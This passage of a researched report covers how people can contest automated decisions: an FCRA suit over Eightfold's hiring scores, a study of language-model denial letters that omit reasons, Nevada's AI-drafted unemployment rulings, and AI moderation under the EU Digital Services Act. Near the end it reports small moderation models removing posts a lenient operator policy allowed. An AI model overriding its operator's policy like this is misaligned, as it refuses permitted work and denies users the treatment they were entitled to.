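| Dispute and reinvestigation | The agency investigates without charge, normally within 30 days, and corrects or deletes anything wrong or unverifiable | She can have the record corrected and the employer told |

Giving applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them would make the most difference, because an applicant could notice that the system had missed her degree while the job was still open. Requiring consent would help less, since an applicant who withholds it may lose her chance at the job.

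The Act doesn't say how long an employer must wait between sending the applicant a copy of the report and rejecting her. Investigating a dispute can take 30 days, and by then somebody else may have the job. Even if the dispute succeeds and the report is corrected, the employer doesn't have to reconsider the applicant. She can also ask the agency for her whole file, but the Act lets the agency leave out credit scores and other "risk scores or predictors", which might include a Match Score. In that case, she could see the score only in the employer's copy.

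Most of these duties fall on employers, but Kistler and Bhaumik sued only Eightfold. They rely on another rule, which lets an agency supply a report for hiring only after the employer certifies that it will follow the steps. They allege that Eightfold never obtained these certifications. If the court agrees, Eightfold would have to require them from its customers, who would then have to follow the steps.

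The plaintiffs need to show only that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the rules, not that their scores were wrong or biased. For wilful violations, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, so a class of 100,000 applicants could claim between $10 million and $100 million. A California law they also rely on sets a minimum of $10,000 for individual suits, but not for class actions like this one. Damages in the millions could change a supplier's behaviour, but they would not get Kistler an interview. She told the New York Times, as quoted in the National Law Review, that employers give her no feedback, "so I can't address the issues". She is partly asking for recourse, and the Act offers very little. She could use it to correct a mistake in her record, but not to find out which new skill would raise her score.

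### When a score is inaccurate

The Act requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". This standard is easy to apply to facts. If Eightfold's profile of Kistler left out ten years of her career, she could prove it with her employment records. Orrick (2026) summarises a case about another factual error, in which a man alleged that a report wrongly linked medical information to him and left him without life insurance.

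A score can also be wrong because the software malfunctioned. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* concerns a coding error that sent lenders inaccurate credit scores for three weeks in 2022. The right score in that case was the one Equifax's system would have produced without the error.

A score is difficult to contest when it seems too low but comes from correct facts and working software. Suppose Kistler got 2 out of 5. Eightfold's engineer says the software ranks candidates by "likelihood of success", but PayPal never employed her, so nobody will find out whether she would have succeeded. Even excellent work in the job would not have proved a low estimate false, because some people with low estimates do succeed. Eightfold also describes the Match Score as measuring fit with one job as the employer has set it up, so she would need the employer's settings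 before she could argue that 2 was wrong.

Statistics can show how accurate such scores are across many candidates. In Eightfold's study, the Match Score ranked the unsuccessful candidate above the successful one in up to 15% of pairs. A plaintiff could use a figure like that to challenge the company's procedures, but it wouldn't show whether her own score of 2 was a mistake. A reinvestigation might consist of running the software again and getting another 2, which is no better a check than rerunning a model on a disputed essay.

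The right to dispute errors would therefore help applicants most with the material behind the score. The complaint quotes Eightfold's privacy policy, which allows for inferences about a person's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert". An applicant could more easily show that a listed skill was wrong than that she was not an introvert. But if the company could not verify a label like "introvert", she would have a good argument for having it deleted.

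### Eightfold's defence

Eightfold denies that the Act applies. In its April 2026 motion to dismiss, it argued that it makes software that employers build into their own hiring systems for internal use (summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). On this view, the employer is analysing information that applicants gave it, and no outside agency is reporting on them. Eightfold also argued that a Match Score is not a consumer report.

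TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) supports this position by comparing Eightfold to a company that sells database software, which doesn't become a reporting agency when its customers store personal data in it. On this view, the classification depends on who gathers and analyses the information and who delivers a report to somebody else. Unlike a database, which returns what the employer put in, Eightfold supplies a judgment that the employer did not have, based partly on what happened to other companies' applicants. The comparison would be a strong defence for a program that only sorted an employer's own files.

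The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the Act, took the plaintiffs' side of this argument in 2024. Under its guidance, a company could count as assembling or evaluating information if it produced scores using data from other employers or public sources, or if it collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The withdrawal didn't change the statute, so the judge has to interpret it for herself.

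Where Eightfold gets its data may decide the case. Kistler and Bhaumik allege "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct proof, that it collected their social media profiles, location data and internet activity records. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) describes this as scraping, or automatically copying data from websites. Eightfold replied that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", in effect denying that it scrapes social media. It also told HR Brew, in *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026), that candidates can view and correct errors. If so, applicants already have part of what the Act would give them, but they can use it only if they know that Eightfold holds a profile on them.

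The two sides may partly be describing the same data in different words. Eightfold told HR Brew about data "authorized by our customers under contract", which could include a public profile that an employer wanted it to consult. According to the complaint, Eightfold's privacy policy names LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow among its sources. Using professional information from these sites is very different from tracking somebody's location, but it could still make Eightfold more than a tool for reading the applications that employers receive.

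The theory would probably be harder to use against an employer that itself put résumés into a general language model. The model's developer would have trained it on text about many people, but would not have gathered information on a particular applicant in order to sell a report about her. The employer could therefore owe applicants nothing under this Act, although state laws such as Colorado's might require notice.

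Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on Eightfold's motion on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled by about the start of September, when Epstein Becker Green described the case. Even if she lets it continue, the plaintiffs must show a concrete injury as well as a broken rule, because Eightfold moved the case from California state court to federal court. In January 2026 the federal appeals court for the region held that every class member who wants money must show such an injury before trial, according to Orrick. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that California's appeal courts disagree on whether the Act requires one in state court. To show that she lost an interview because of a score, Kistler would need to know the score and whether anyone at PayPal used it.

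## Benefit claims: written reasons for denial and Nevada's appeals

A private employer in the United States can usually turn down an applicant without giving reasons, but a state that stops someone's welfare payments must follow a fair procedure. The Constitution forbids states to take away what the law entitles a person to without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court set out what this requires in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The decision starts from what a person needs in order to show that an agency is wrong, which makes it a good standard for letters and rulings that a language model writes.

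### Notice and a hearing before payments stop

Twenty New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his aid for refusing counselling for drug addiction, but he maintained that he did not use drugs. Accepting the counselling might have restored his payments, a form of recourse, but he wanted to show that the city had its facts wrong. Another plaintiff, Altagracia Guzman, disputed a rule rather than a fact. She argued that the city's requirement to cooperate in suing her estranged husband did not apply to her case.

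Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified discussed it with her and could then recommend ending the aid. If a supervisor agreed, the city sent the recipient a letter explaining why. She had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and she could send a written statement. She could appear in person only at a later hearing, after the payments had stopped. State rules called for that hearing within ten working days of her request and a decision within another twelve, but officials missed these deadlines.

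The Court held that the state must offer a hearing before it stops the payments. It must tell the recipient its reasons in detail and in time for her to respond. She must be able to present her evidence and arguments in person to whoever decides, and to question the witnesses against her. She may bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. The decision maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, and should state the reasons for the result and the evidence behind it.

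The Court reached this result by weighing the recipient's interest against the state's wish to save money and staff time. Welfare pays for food, clothing, housing and medical care, so a mistake can leave an eligible person with nothing to live on while she waits for a hearing. Having to find food and shelter every day also makes her less able to contest the agency's decision. Even if a later hearing won her the missing payments, she would already have gone weeks without them. The state also has an interest in not cutting off people who qualify.

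*Goldberg* concerned people who were already receiving aid, not people applying for the first time. The Court mentioned unemployment compensation among the benefits that the Constitution protects, but its reason for requiring a hearing before payments stop was that welfare recipients have nothing else to live on. A person who is denied public housing or unemployment benefits therefore can't automatically claim everything that the New York plaintiffs won.

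### A true reason that doesn't help

A letter can give a true reason and still mislead the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, published in November 2026, studies letters about refusals by conventional software. A program makes the decision by applying fixed rules, and a language model only writes the explanation, so it is not a model evaluator. The rules show which facts caused each refusal, so a researcher can check the letter exactly. In the résumé experiments, nobody could see directly what had caused a decision.

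In one test case, a family applies for public housing. Federal rules bar families that have net assets over $100,000 or own a home suitable to live in, and both rules disqualify this family. The model Gemma-4-12B was given the rules and the application. It wrote that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation, but it did not mention the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

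The explanation lacks recourse validity, because no change to the facts it cites can reverse the decision. The study uses a stricter definition, in which what the person asked for must stay the same. If a student applies for a particular federal grant, telling her to apply for a different kind of aid doesn't count as recourse.

To work out whether an explanation passes, the study first lists the *reasons* for the refusal. A reason here is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal by itself, whatever the other facts are. Let C be the facts that the letter cites and that the person could change without asking for something else. The explanation has recourse validity if and only if

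C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

The letter must cite at least one fact from every reason. If it misses a reason completely, the person will be refused again even if she changes everything in the letter, because the facts that make up the missed reason stay the same and are enough for a refusal. If the letter cites at least one fact from every reason, the facts she keeps don't contain a complete reason, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval.

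Suppose a student applies for food assistance but is ineligible for two independent reasons. She is enrolled at least half-time without qualifying for a student exemption, and her income is too high.

| Facts the letter cites | Covers the student reason | Covers the income reason | Changing them can win approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No | Yes | No |
| Enrolment and lack of an exemption | Yes | No | No |
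| Enrolment and income | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second letter explains the student rule completely but doesn't help her. The third leaves out the exemption but does help, because she could satisfy that rule by leaving her course. A letter that gives only one fact can also help if that fact is part of every reason. In one of the study's systems, which controls access to software projects, every reason depended on whether the person had a certain role, so naming the role was enough.

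An incomplete letter can also spoil an appeal, although the study doesn't cover appeals. Suppose the housing agency has overvalued a family's savings and also has an old record of a home that the family sold years ago. If the letter mentions only the savings, the family will bring bank statements and win that point, but still lose the appeal because they had no reason to bring proof of the sale. This is why the detailed notice in *Goldberg* matters as much as the hearing.

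### How often models leave out a reason

The study used seven rule systems. Three cover US benefits, namely food assistance (SNAP), public housing and federal student aid, and the other four control access to computer systems. The study drew 420 refusals from these systems, half with a single reason and half with several. Twenty language models, from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote 141,750 explanations of the refusals across various prompts. The standard prompt included the rules and asked for two to four sentences for an official log. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. The author checked 200 of these lists by hand and reached the same verdict on 95% of them.

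Checking whether the reason in a letter is true works well when the refusal has only one reason. If one explanation by a small model gives the person a way to reverse the decision and another doesn't, the check picks the useful one about 93% of the time. When a refusal has several reasons, it does so 49% of the time across all 20 models, no better than chance. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully cited a true reason in these cases, 37% still left the person refused. The figure was 79% for Gemma-3-12B and 1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

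Under the standard prompt, the five frontier models gave valid explanations for 92% to 99% of the denials with several reasons, while the eleven smallest models did so for 23% to 70%. The small models would have done better by picking the same number of relevant facts at random. The table shows how the average success rate falls as the number of reasons increases.

| Independent reasons | Small models | Small models told to name every rule | Four open models with reasoning switched on | Frontier models |
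|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

So even a frontier model would send about one person in six back for another refusal when there were four or more reasons. The bottom row is based on only 34 cases, and the frontier models ran with little reasoning effort. With more effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 76% to 93% on these cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely improved.

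How much this matters depends on how many claimants have several reasons against them. The study can't show that, because it counted every combination of facts as equally likely. Counted that way, 96% of public housing refusals had at least two reasons, but real applicants presumably have fewer disqualifying facts at once. If most have one or two, an agency using a frontier model would seldom send a letter that fails this test. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to protect claimants' data, would send such letters much more often.

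The rules are also simplified. The food assistance rules cover only people who live alone, and they are based on regulations that lag behind recent changes in the law. The program treats each fact as something a person can change separately, which is not always realistic. For instance, if the family sold its home, the money might put its assets over the limit again.

### What makes the letters better

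The simplest remedy was to add one sentence to the prompt telling the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. All fourteen open models whose success rates had started below 90% improved, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Letting a model reason before it answered also helped, raising the success rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. Two models given both changes reached 97% to 98% overall, but only 84% to 90% when a refusal had four or more reasons.

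Asking the model to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference, which is surprising because a refused claimant would ask that very question. Asking for a letter addressed to the person improved most of the small models when length was unlimited, but the gain came mainly from the extra length.

The most dependable remedy is to give the model the reasons for the decision, since the program that made it can compute them. Three small models that received the full list of reasons produced valid explanations 95% of the time on average. When the strongest open model, Gemma-4-31B, had to explain refusals without seeing the rules, its rate of valid explanations fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. An agency that gave a chatbot only the claim and the result would also be having it explain refusals without the rules.

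A longer list of facts can be less useful to the claimant. When told to name every rule, the small models cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and more of the facts were irrelevant. A letter that listed every fact on the application form would pass the test but tell the claimant very little, and she might needlessly give up a course or sell a car. Official guidance on US credit rules creates the opposite risk by advising lenders that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Someone with five independent reasons against her could receive a letter that follows this guidance, act on everything in it, and still be refused.

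Recourse validity is also a generous measure, because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would win approval, not that the letter recommends that change. The study also tested the changes that the letters proposed. When 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, wrote directly to the person, following the letter exactly won approval for 8% to 56% of explanations, although 37% to 95% had recourse validity. Some of this gap must come from letters that explain the refusal without proposing a specific change.

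The study treated facts such as age, citizenship and certain past convictions as fixed. Under that assumption, applicants could do nothing to reverse 45% of the food assistance refusals with several reasons, 70% of those for student aid and 86% of those for public housing, again with every combination counted equally. A good letter to these applicants would make clear that reapplying is pointless unless the agency has a fact wrong. The study did not measure whether models include this.

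An agency could have a second model check the letters before sending them. It would have to ask that model whether acting on the letter would work, not whether the reasons are correct. When asked the first question, GPT-6 Luna could tell a useful letter from a useless one 97% of the time. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, did so only 67% of the time, so the agency would first have to test its checker against the rules.

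### Language models elsewhere in benefits agencies

Other uses affect claimants less visibly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites work by Kennan and colleagues at Georgetown University, who used language models to turn food assistance and Medicaid policy into program code. The code was accurate but incomplete. Incomplete code could do more harm than a poor letter. If it omits an exemption, the program will refuse people who qualify, and a letter that describes the code perfectly will not reveal the mistake. The claimant would have to check the law to find it. The study also cites research in which caseworkers followed a chatbot's answers to questions about food assistance.

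The U.S. Department of Labor, which handles some benefits, lists a deployed generative assistant that summarises, searches and compares documents for its staff. It also lists a deployed tool that extracts information from forms for continuing benefits and picks out the cases that need a human examiner. The department does not describe this second tool as a language model, and it does not say that either tool decides claims.

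### Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals

Nevada has gone further by having a language model draft rulings when people appeal a denial of unemployment benefits. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) handles these appeals. During the pandemic, claims rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). By 2023, more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. DETR began working with Google in September 2023, and the state approved a contract in August 2024.

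Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024) describes the plan. An appeals referee, the state employee who decides the case, first holds a hearing by video. The agency then gives a transcript and the evidence to a Google model. The system also retrieves relevant passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals and gives them to the model. The model drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. The referee signs the draft if she agrees with it. Otherwise, she revises it, and DETR investigates why the two rulings differed.

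Google's Adelina Cooke told state lawmakers in May 2024 that the system "does not make any decisions or determinations" (Nevada Legislature, *Joint Interim Standing Committee on Commerce and Labor Draft Minutes*, 2024). This is legally correct, because a draft has no effect until a referee signs it. But the model proposes the result and writes the reasons, so it has a much larger role than the models in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*. A simple program can't check its drafts either, because an appeal may depend on which witness to believe, and a transcript doesn't record how witnesses spoke.

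The contract requires a 90% success rate, measured by the share of drafts that state workers judge correct, and DETR wants a somewhat higher rate. A committee was to meet weekly during development and quarterly afterwards to look for bias and for *hallucinations*, which are statements that a model presents as fact without any basis. Under the contract, Google can't access information that identifies claimants or use the case data for other purposes.

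The 90% requirement leaves a lot for the referee to do:

wrong rulings = appeals × share of wrong drafts × share of wrong drafts that referees miss

If 10% of the drafts in 1,000 appeals were wrong, referees would have 100 to correct. If they missed half of those, 50 people or employers would get a wrong ruling, and if they missed one in ten, 10 would. DETR has published no estimate of the share referees miss. The requirement also treats all errors alike, although wrongly refusing someone who has no income does more harm than wrongly paying them.

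Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems for Colorado and the federal government, told Gizmodo that such a tool should go into use only if it is at least as good as a human. That is a sensible test, but Nevada would also need to know how often its referees are wrong. DETR tests the tool on old appeals. If it treats the old rulings as correct, it will count a draft that corrects a referee's mistake as an error, much as a model's fair mark counted against it when a lecturer had been too harsh.

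### The time for review and the effect of a mistake

The agency's main argument is speed. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* (2024) gives DETR's early estimate that referees took three hours on average to review a hearing and write a ruling, and that the model could do both in five minutes. *Goldberg* supports part of this argument, because waiting harms people with no other income the most. But the agency had already cut the backlog from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, before the tool's planned launch, so the tool can't explain much of that reduction.

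Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings are possible only "if the review is very cursory". The agency's figures on this have changed. In May 2025 its IT chief, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that the model took two minutes and the referee another three to five, and that hearings can last five hours. No one can reread the transcript of a five-hour hearing in five minutes, so the referee would depend on memory and on whatever the draft includes. Stanfield answered that referees took part in the hearing and know what to look for.

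By March 2026 the agency expected a review to take 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. It estimated that a ruling without the tool took anywhere from ten minutes to several hours. Adding five minutes for the draft, a ruling with the tool would take 15 to 35 minutes, which saves well over two hours on a three-hour case but loses time on a ten-minute one. The longer review makes the safeguard more believable but reduces the time saved. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents and thought the platform was secure, but worried that referees would trust the drafts too much.

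In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents in the appeal. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, says the agency has fixed both problems. A claimant or her lawyer could catch a wrong law by looking it up. A missed document is harder to notice because the ruling can seem complete without it. The claimant would have to realise that the ruling never deals with, say, a letter she submitted from her employer.

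Mistakes about facts are also harder to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If a model invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, the court may have to accept the invented fact. The referee's review, in which the claimant takes no part, may therefore be her best chance of getting the mistake corrected.

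A copy of the draft would help her by showing what the referee changed and whether a disputed fact first appeared in the model's text. The agency will have this material if it investigates disagreements as planned, but none of the accounts of the system mentions giving it to claimants. Matthew Dahl, a Yale researcher who has studied legal AI tools, warned in Gizmodo that it is hard to reconstruct later why such a model wrote what it did. Keeping the draft would at least show which errors were the model's and which were the referee's, though it would not explain why the model made them.

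Claimants may not even know about the tool. State senator Dina Neal objects that the agency does not ask for claimants' consent. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, adds in *Wrong answers, faster* (2026), an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, that they can't opt out. An opt-out would be practical here, because referees already know how to write rulings themselves, and a claimant who used it would mainly risk a longer wait.

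Driscoll also argues that the system raises a constitutional question under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a later Supreme Court case that requires courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the government's interest in efficiency. The claimant's interest is strong, but she still gets a hearing before a human referee. A court would therefore probably want evidence that the drafts make wrong rulings more likely, and most of it would have to come from DETR. The requirement in *Goldberg* that decision makers state their own reasons may fit better, since a signed draft shows that the referee accepted the model's reasons but not that the referee would have reached them without the draft. No court appears to have ruled on this.

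### Conflicting accounts of whether the tool is in use

Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a government technology award, claims that the tool cut decision time by up to 75%. It says consistency between cases had "significantly improved" but gives no measurement. Route Fifty also described the tool as working on current appeals.

The Nevada Independent's March 2026 report, which AP (2026) carried on March 10, contradicts this. According to the report, the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it in the coming weeks. Poor accuracy had delayed the launch, and Sewell said that teaching the system to make accurate rulings "is taking a lot longer than we thought". The state had spent about $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million. The later account is more believable because it includes admissions the agency had no reason to invent.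 The 75% figure may come from tests, so it should not count as evidence about real claimants.

Driscoll's article describes the tool as already in use but gives no results from it. Sewell has told critics that a person will review everything and that two state workers will be involved in each case. An earlier bill on state oversight of AI failed, and Neal plans to bring one back in the 2027 legislative session. Until DETR publishes how often referees change the drafts, and in whose favour, a claimant who suspects that the model got her case wrong will have only her own ruling as evidence.

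## Content removal under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform that removes a post to tell the user whether software was involved. The user can also complain to the platform and take the dispute to an independent body, at little or no cost. The law covers moderation software of every kind, so most figures on how the Act works don't separate language models from older programs.

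A photographer from Czechia used this route in December 2025, after Facebook removed one of the photographer's artistic nudes even though both nipples were blurred in line with Meta's rules. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, disagreed with Facebook, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the case but does not record whether a person or a program made the removal decision.

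### What the platform has to tell the user

Under Article 17 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the platform must send the user a *statement of reasons* by the time the restriction starts. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule that the post broke, and the ways to object. It must also disclose any use of automated means to find the post or decide what to do with it. A statement to the photographer would have had to cite the rule on nudity, and the photographer could then have replied that the picture followed it.

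Article 17 requires the platform to tell users when it used automation to make a decision, but not to name the model, its version or its instructions. Users therefore don't learn enough to rerun the decision.

Platforms also file these statements in a public database. In the six months to early September 2026, 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion statements, 43% of which reported fully automated decisions, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. These totals are a poor guide to what happens to social media posts. Kieran Maynard's re-analysis, *EU · DSA Transparency Database*, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the data and that Google Shopping alone takes down hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

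### Complaining to the platform

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain, online and free of charge. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay, but the Act doesn't set a deadline in days. The smallest companies are exempt from these rules and from those on outside bodies.

A platform may use software alone to make the first decision about a post, but appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and those decisions can't rest solely on automated means. The wording is unclear about how closely a person must examine each post.

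Users appealed 165 million decisions internally in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This reversal rate shows that appealing is often worthwhile but, as with rescored essays in Texas, it is not an error rate.

The complaint form itself can keep users from making their case. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals (reported by RTÉ). The photographer's best argument was such an explanation. On November 30, 2026, the Commission legally bound Meta to a set of commitments on the reporting of illegal content and complaints about moderation. Meta has four months to comply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU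 forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, objects that the changes are superficial and leave problems such as unjustified account suspensions unsolved.

### Taking the dispute to an outside body

Article 21 lets the user choose any dispute body that a national regulator has certified for the kind of content in question. Its wording does not appear to require the user to complain to the platform first.

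| Step | Cost to the user | Time | Does the result bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | None | By the start of the restriction | Not a review |
| Complaint to the platform | None | No fixed limit for the answer | The platform must reverse if the grounds are sufficient |
| Outside body | None, or a nominal fee | 90 days, or up to 180 if highly complex | No |
| Court | Depends on national law | Open at any stage | Yes |

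If the user wins, the platform pays the outside body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith. These terms are much better than those for a Texas family, which risks $50 to contest the score of one essay.

Because users choose the body and platforms pay for it, a body could attract more paid work by ruling for users. The Act forbids linking the pay of a body's members to the outcome of cases, but the body as a whole may still benefit from a reputation for favouring users.

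Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received over 24,000 disputes and accepted about 12,400 as eligible. It took an average of 65 days to reach a decision, which was soon enough for a photographer's portfolio but would be too late for a post about an election the following week.

The Centre was able to examine removed content in nearly 600 cases, and it disagreed with the platform's decision in 52% of them. It disagreed in 48% of the cases about nudity and 65% of those about restricted goods and services. These percentages aren't error rates either, and here the platforms had also supplied only some of the disputed posts.

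### Why a default ruling is not a finding of error

The Centre needs to see a post to judge its removal, so it asks the platform for a copy. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a *default decision* in the user's favour without deciding whether the post broke the rules.

| Appeals Centre Europe's decisions, April 2025 to March 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
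| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre found the platforms wrong in 59% of the cases where it saw the content. Counting the defaults as errors would raise that figure to 88%. The gap is probably larger for suspended accounts. The Centre accepted over 5,000 disputes about suspensions but received the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in only 35% of those.

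Some platforms say they can't find the missing content, even when the user has given all the agreed details. Others send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Defaults are less common when someone complains that a platform left a harmful post up, because the Centre can often follow the link and see the post for itself, whereas only the platform can produce a post that it has taken down.

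Other bodies have the same difficulty. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a body in Berlin. In cases about restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the post, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and decided almost all of those in the user's favour. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases, compared with 72.1% of the cases where it examined the substance.

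Default rulings are justified because without them a platform could block every case by staying silent. But they give the user no reasoning to use in court and identify no mistake for the platform to learn from. They also aren't binding, so a platform that ignores one risks little beyond the fees and possible attention from regulators.

### What platforms do with the rulings

Eder and colleagues measured how often platforms handled content as User Rights recommended, including cases where User Rights had confirmed the platform's decision. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. At TikTok, 69% of users got what they had asked for, compared with 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in platforms taking part. Appeals Centre Europe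 gets no consistent data on whether platforms follow its rulings.

Some disputes end sooner, without a ruling, because User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision. This settled 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, but the share was more than half at one platform and only about 2% at another. Many users may have needed little more than for someone to read their explanation.

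### Language models that read the policy

To automate moderation, platforms used to turn their policies into guidelines, have people label thousands of posts by them, and train a program to imitate the labels. With a language model, a platform can skip the labelling and put the policy itself into the prompt, followed by the post. The model returns a category such as "hate" or "not violating". *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify, named the method and described its risks.

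This is attractive because staff can change a rule by editing a sentence. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose. The model reads a policy supplied by the developer using it and returns a decision with an explanation. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the platform doesn't have full control, because the company that developed the model may have given the model instructions that take priority over the platform's.

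Meta has publicly gone furthest in using AI to moderate content. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes "more advanced AI systems" without calling them language models, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identifies the tools as built on large language models. They have already replaced half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta expects AI to handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

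None of these accounts shows that Meta gives its models the policy as a prompt. The company reportedly trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so their outputs may reflect those decisions as well as the written rules. Spotify's researchers tested the method on real user requests but say their set-up does not represent any live system.

### When the wording changes

Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 requests for music playlists into categories such as hate, self-harm and not violating. Moderators had already labelled the requests. The researchers rewrote the policy in several ways without intending to change its meaning. Accuracy was highest when the policy used bullet points and sections, and lowest when it used wordy descriptions. Putting the same text into different file formats, such as XML or JSON, also changed the accuracy.

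Two versions, one with altered punctuation and one more concise, had almost the same average accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%). But they gave different results for some requests and did better on different categories. This is another example of predictive multiplicity, caused here by punctuation and phrasing.

Two wordings can be equally accurate and still lead to different decisions on many posts. Suppose a model judges the same 1,000 posts under each wording, either removing each one or leaving it up, and gets 790 right both times. If it makes the same 210 mistakes, every post gets the same result. If none of the mistakes overlap, 420 posts get a different result depending on the wording.

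Larger changes to the policy can look harmless for a similar reason. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that the researchers had also judged by hand. They gave the models either brief definitions of each type of harm or longer versions of the policy. The longer versions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged, bringing it closer to the share the researchers flagged. In the university marking experiment, by contrast, the full rubric didn't help.

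Between 95% and 96% of the models' decisions stayed the same across the versions of the policy. Most posts are harmless under any policy, so this percentage can be high even when many flagged posts are affected. If a model flags 80 posts in 1,000 under a short policy and only 40 of those under a detailed one, 96% of its decisions are unchanged, but half of the posts it flagged are no longer flagged.

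Majumdar and colleagues also asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions. The models cited similar rules when they agreed and quite different ones when they disagreed. When they disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, one model more often cited the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. A user who receives a statement of reasons citing only the definition could therefore have a good argument based on an exception that the model did not cite.

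A model may also apply its own standard of what is acceptable instead of the policy it is given. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two small models decide whether to remove or allow posts, first with no policy and then with a lenient one. Under the lenient policy, the models still removed 20% to 49% of the posts they had removed before, which the researchers count as resistance. These figures overstate resistance because some of the posts, such as those with explicit dehumanisation, also break the lenient policy, so a model that removed them again was following its instructions.

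*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes replacing the written policy with precedents. Each past case that is similar enough to a new post counts as a vote on it, and staff change the policy by relabelling cases. A user could then argue that a particular precedent was wrong or didn't resemble the post, which is easier than arguing about how a model interpreted a paragraph of policy. To make this possible, the platform would have to disclose the precedents.

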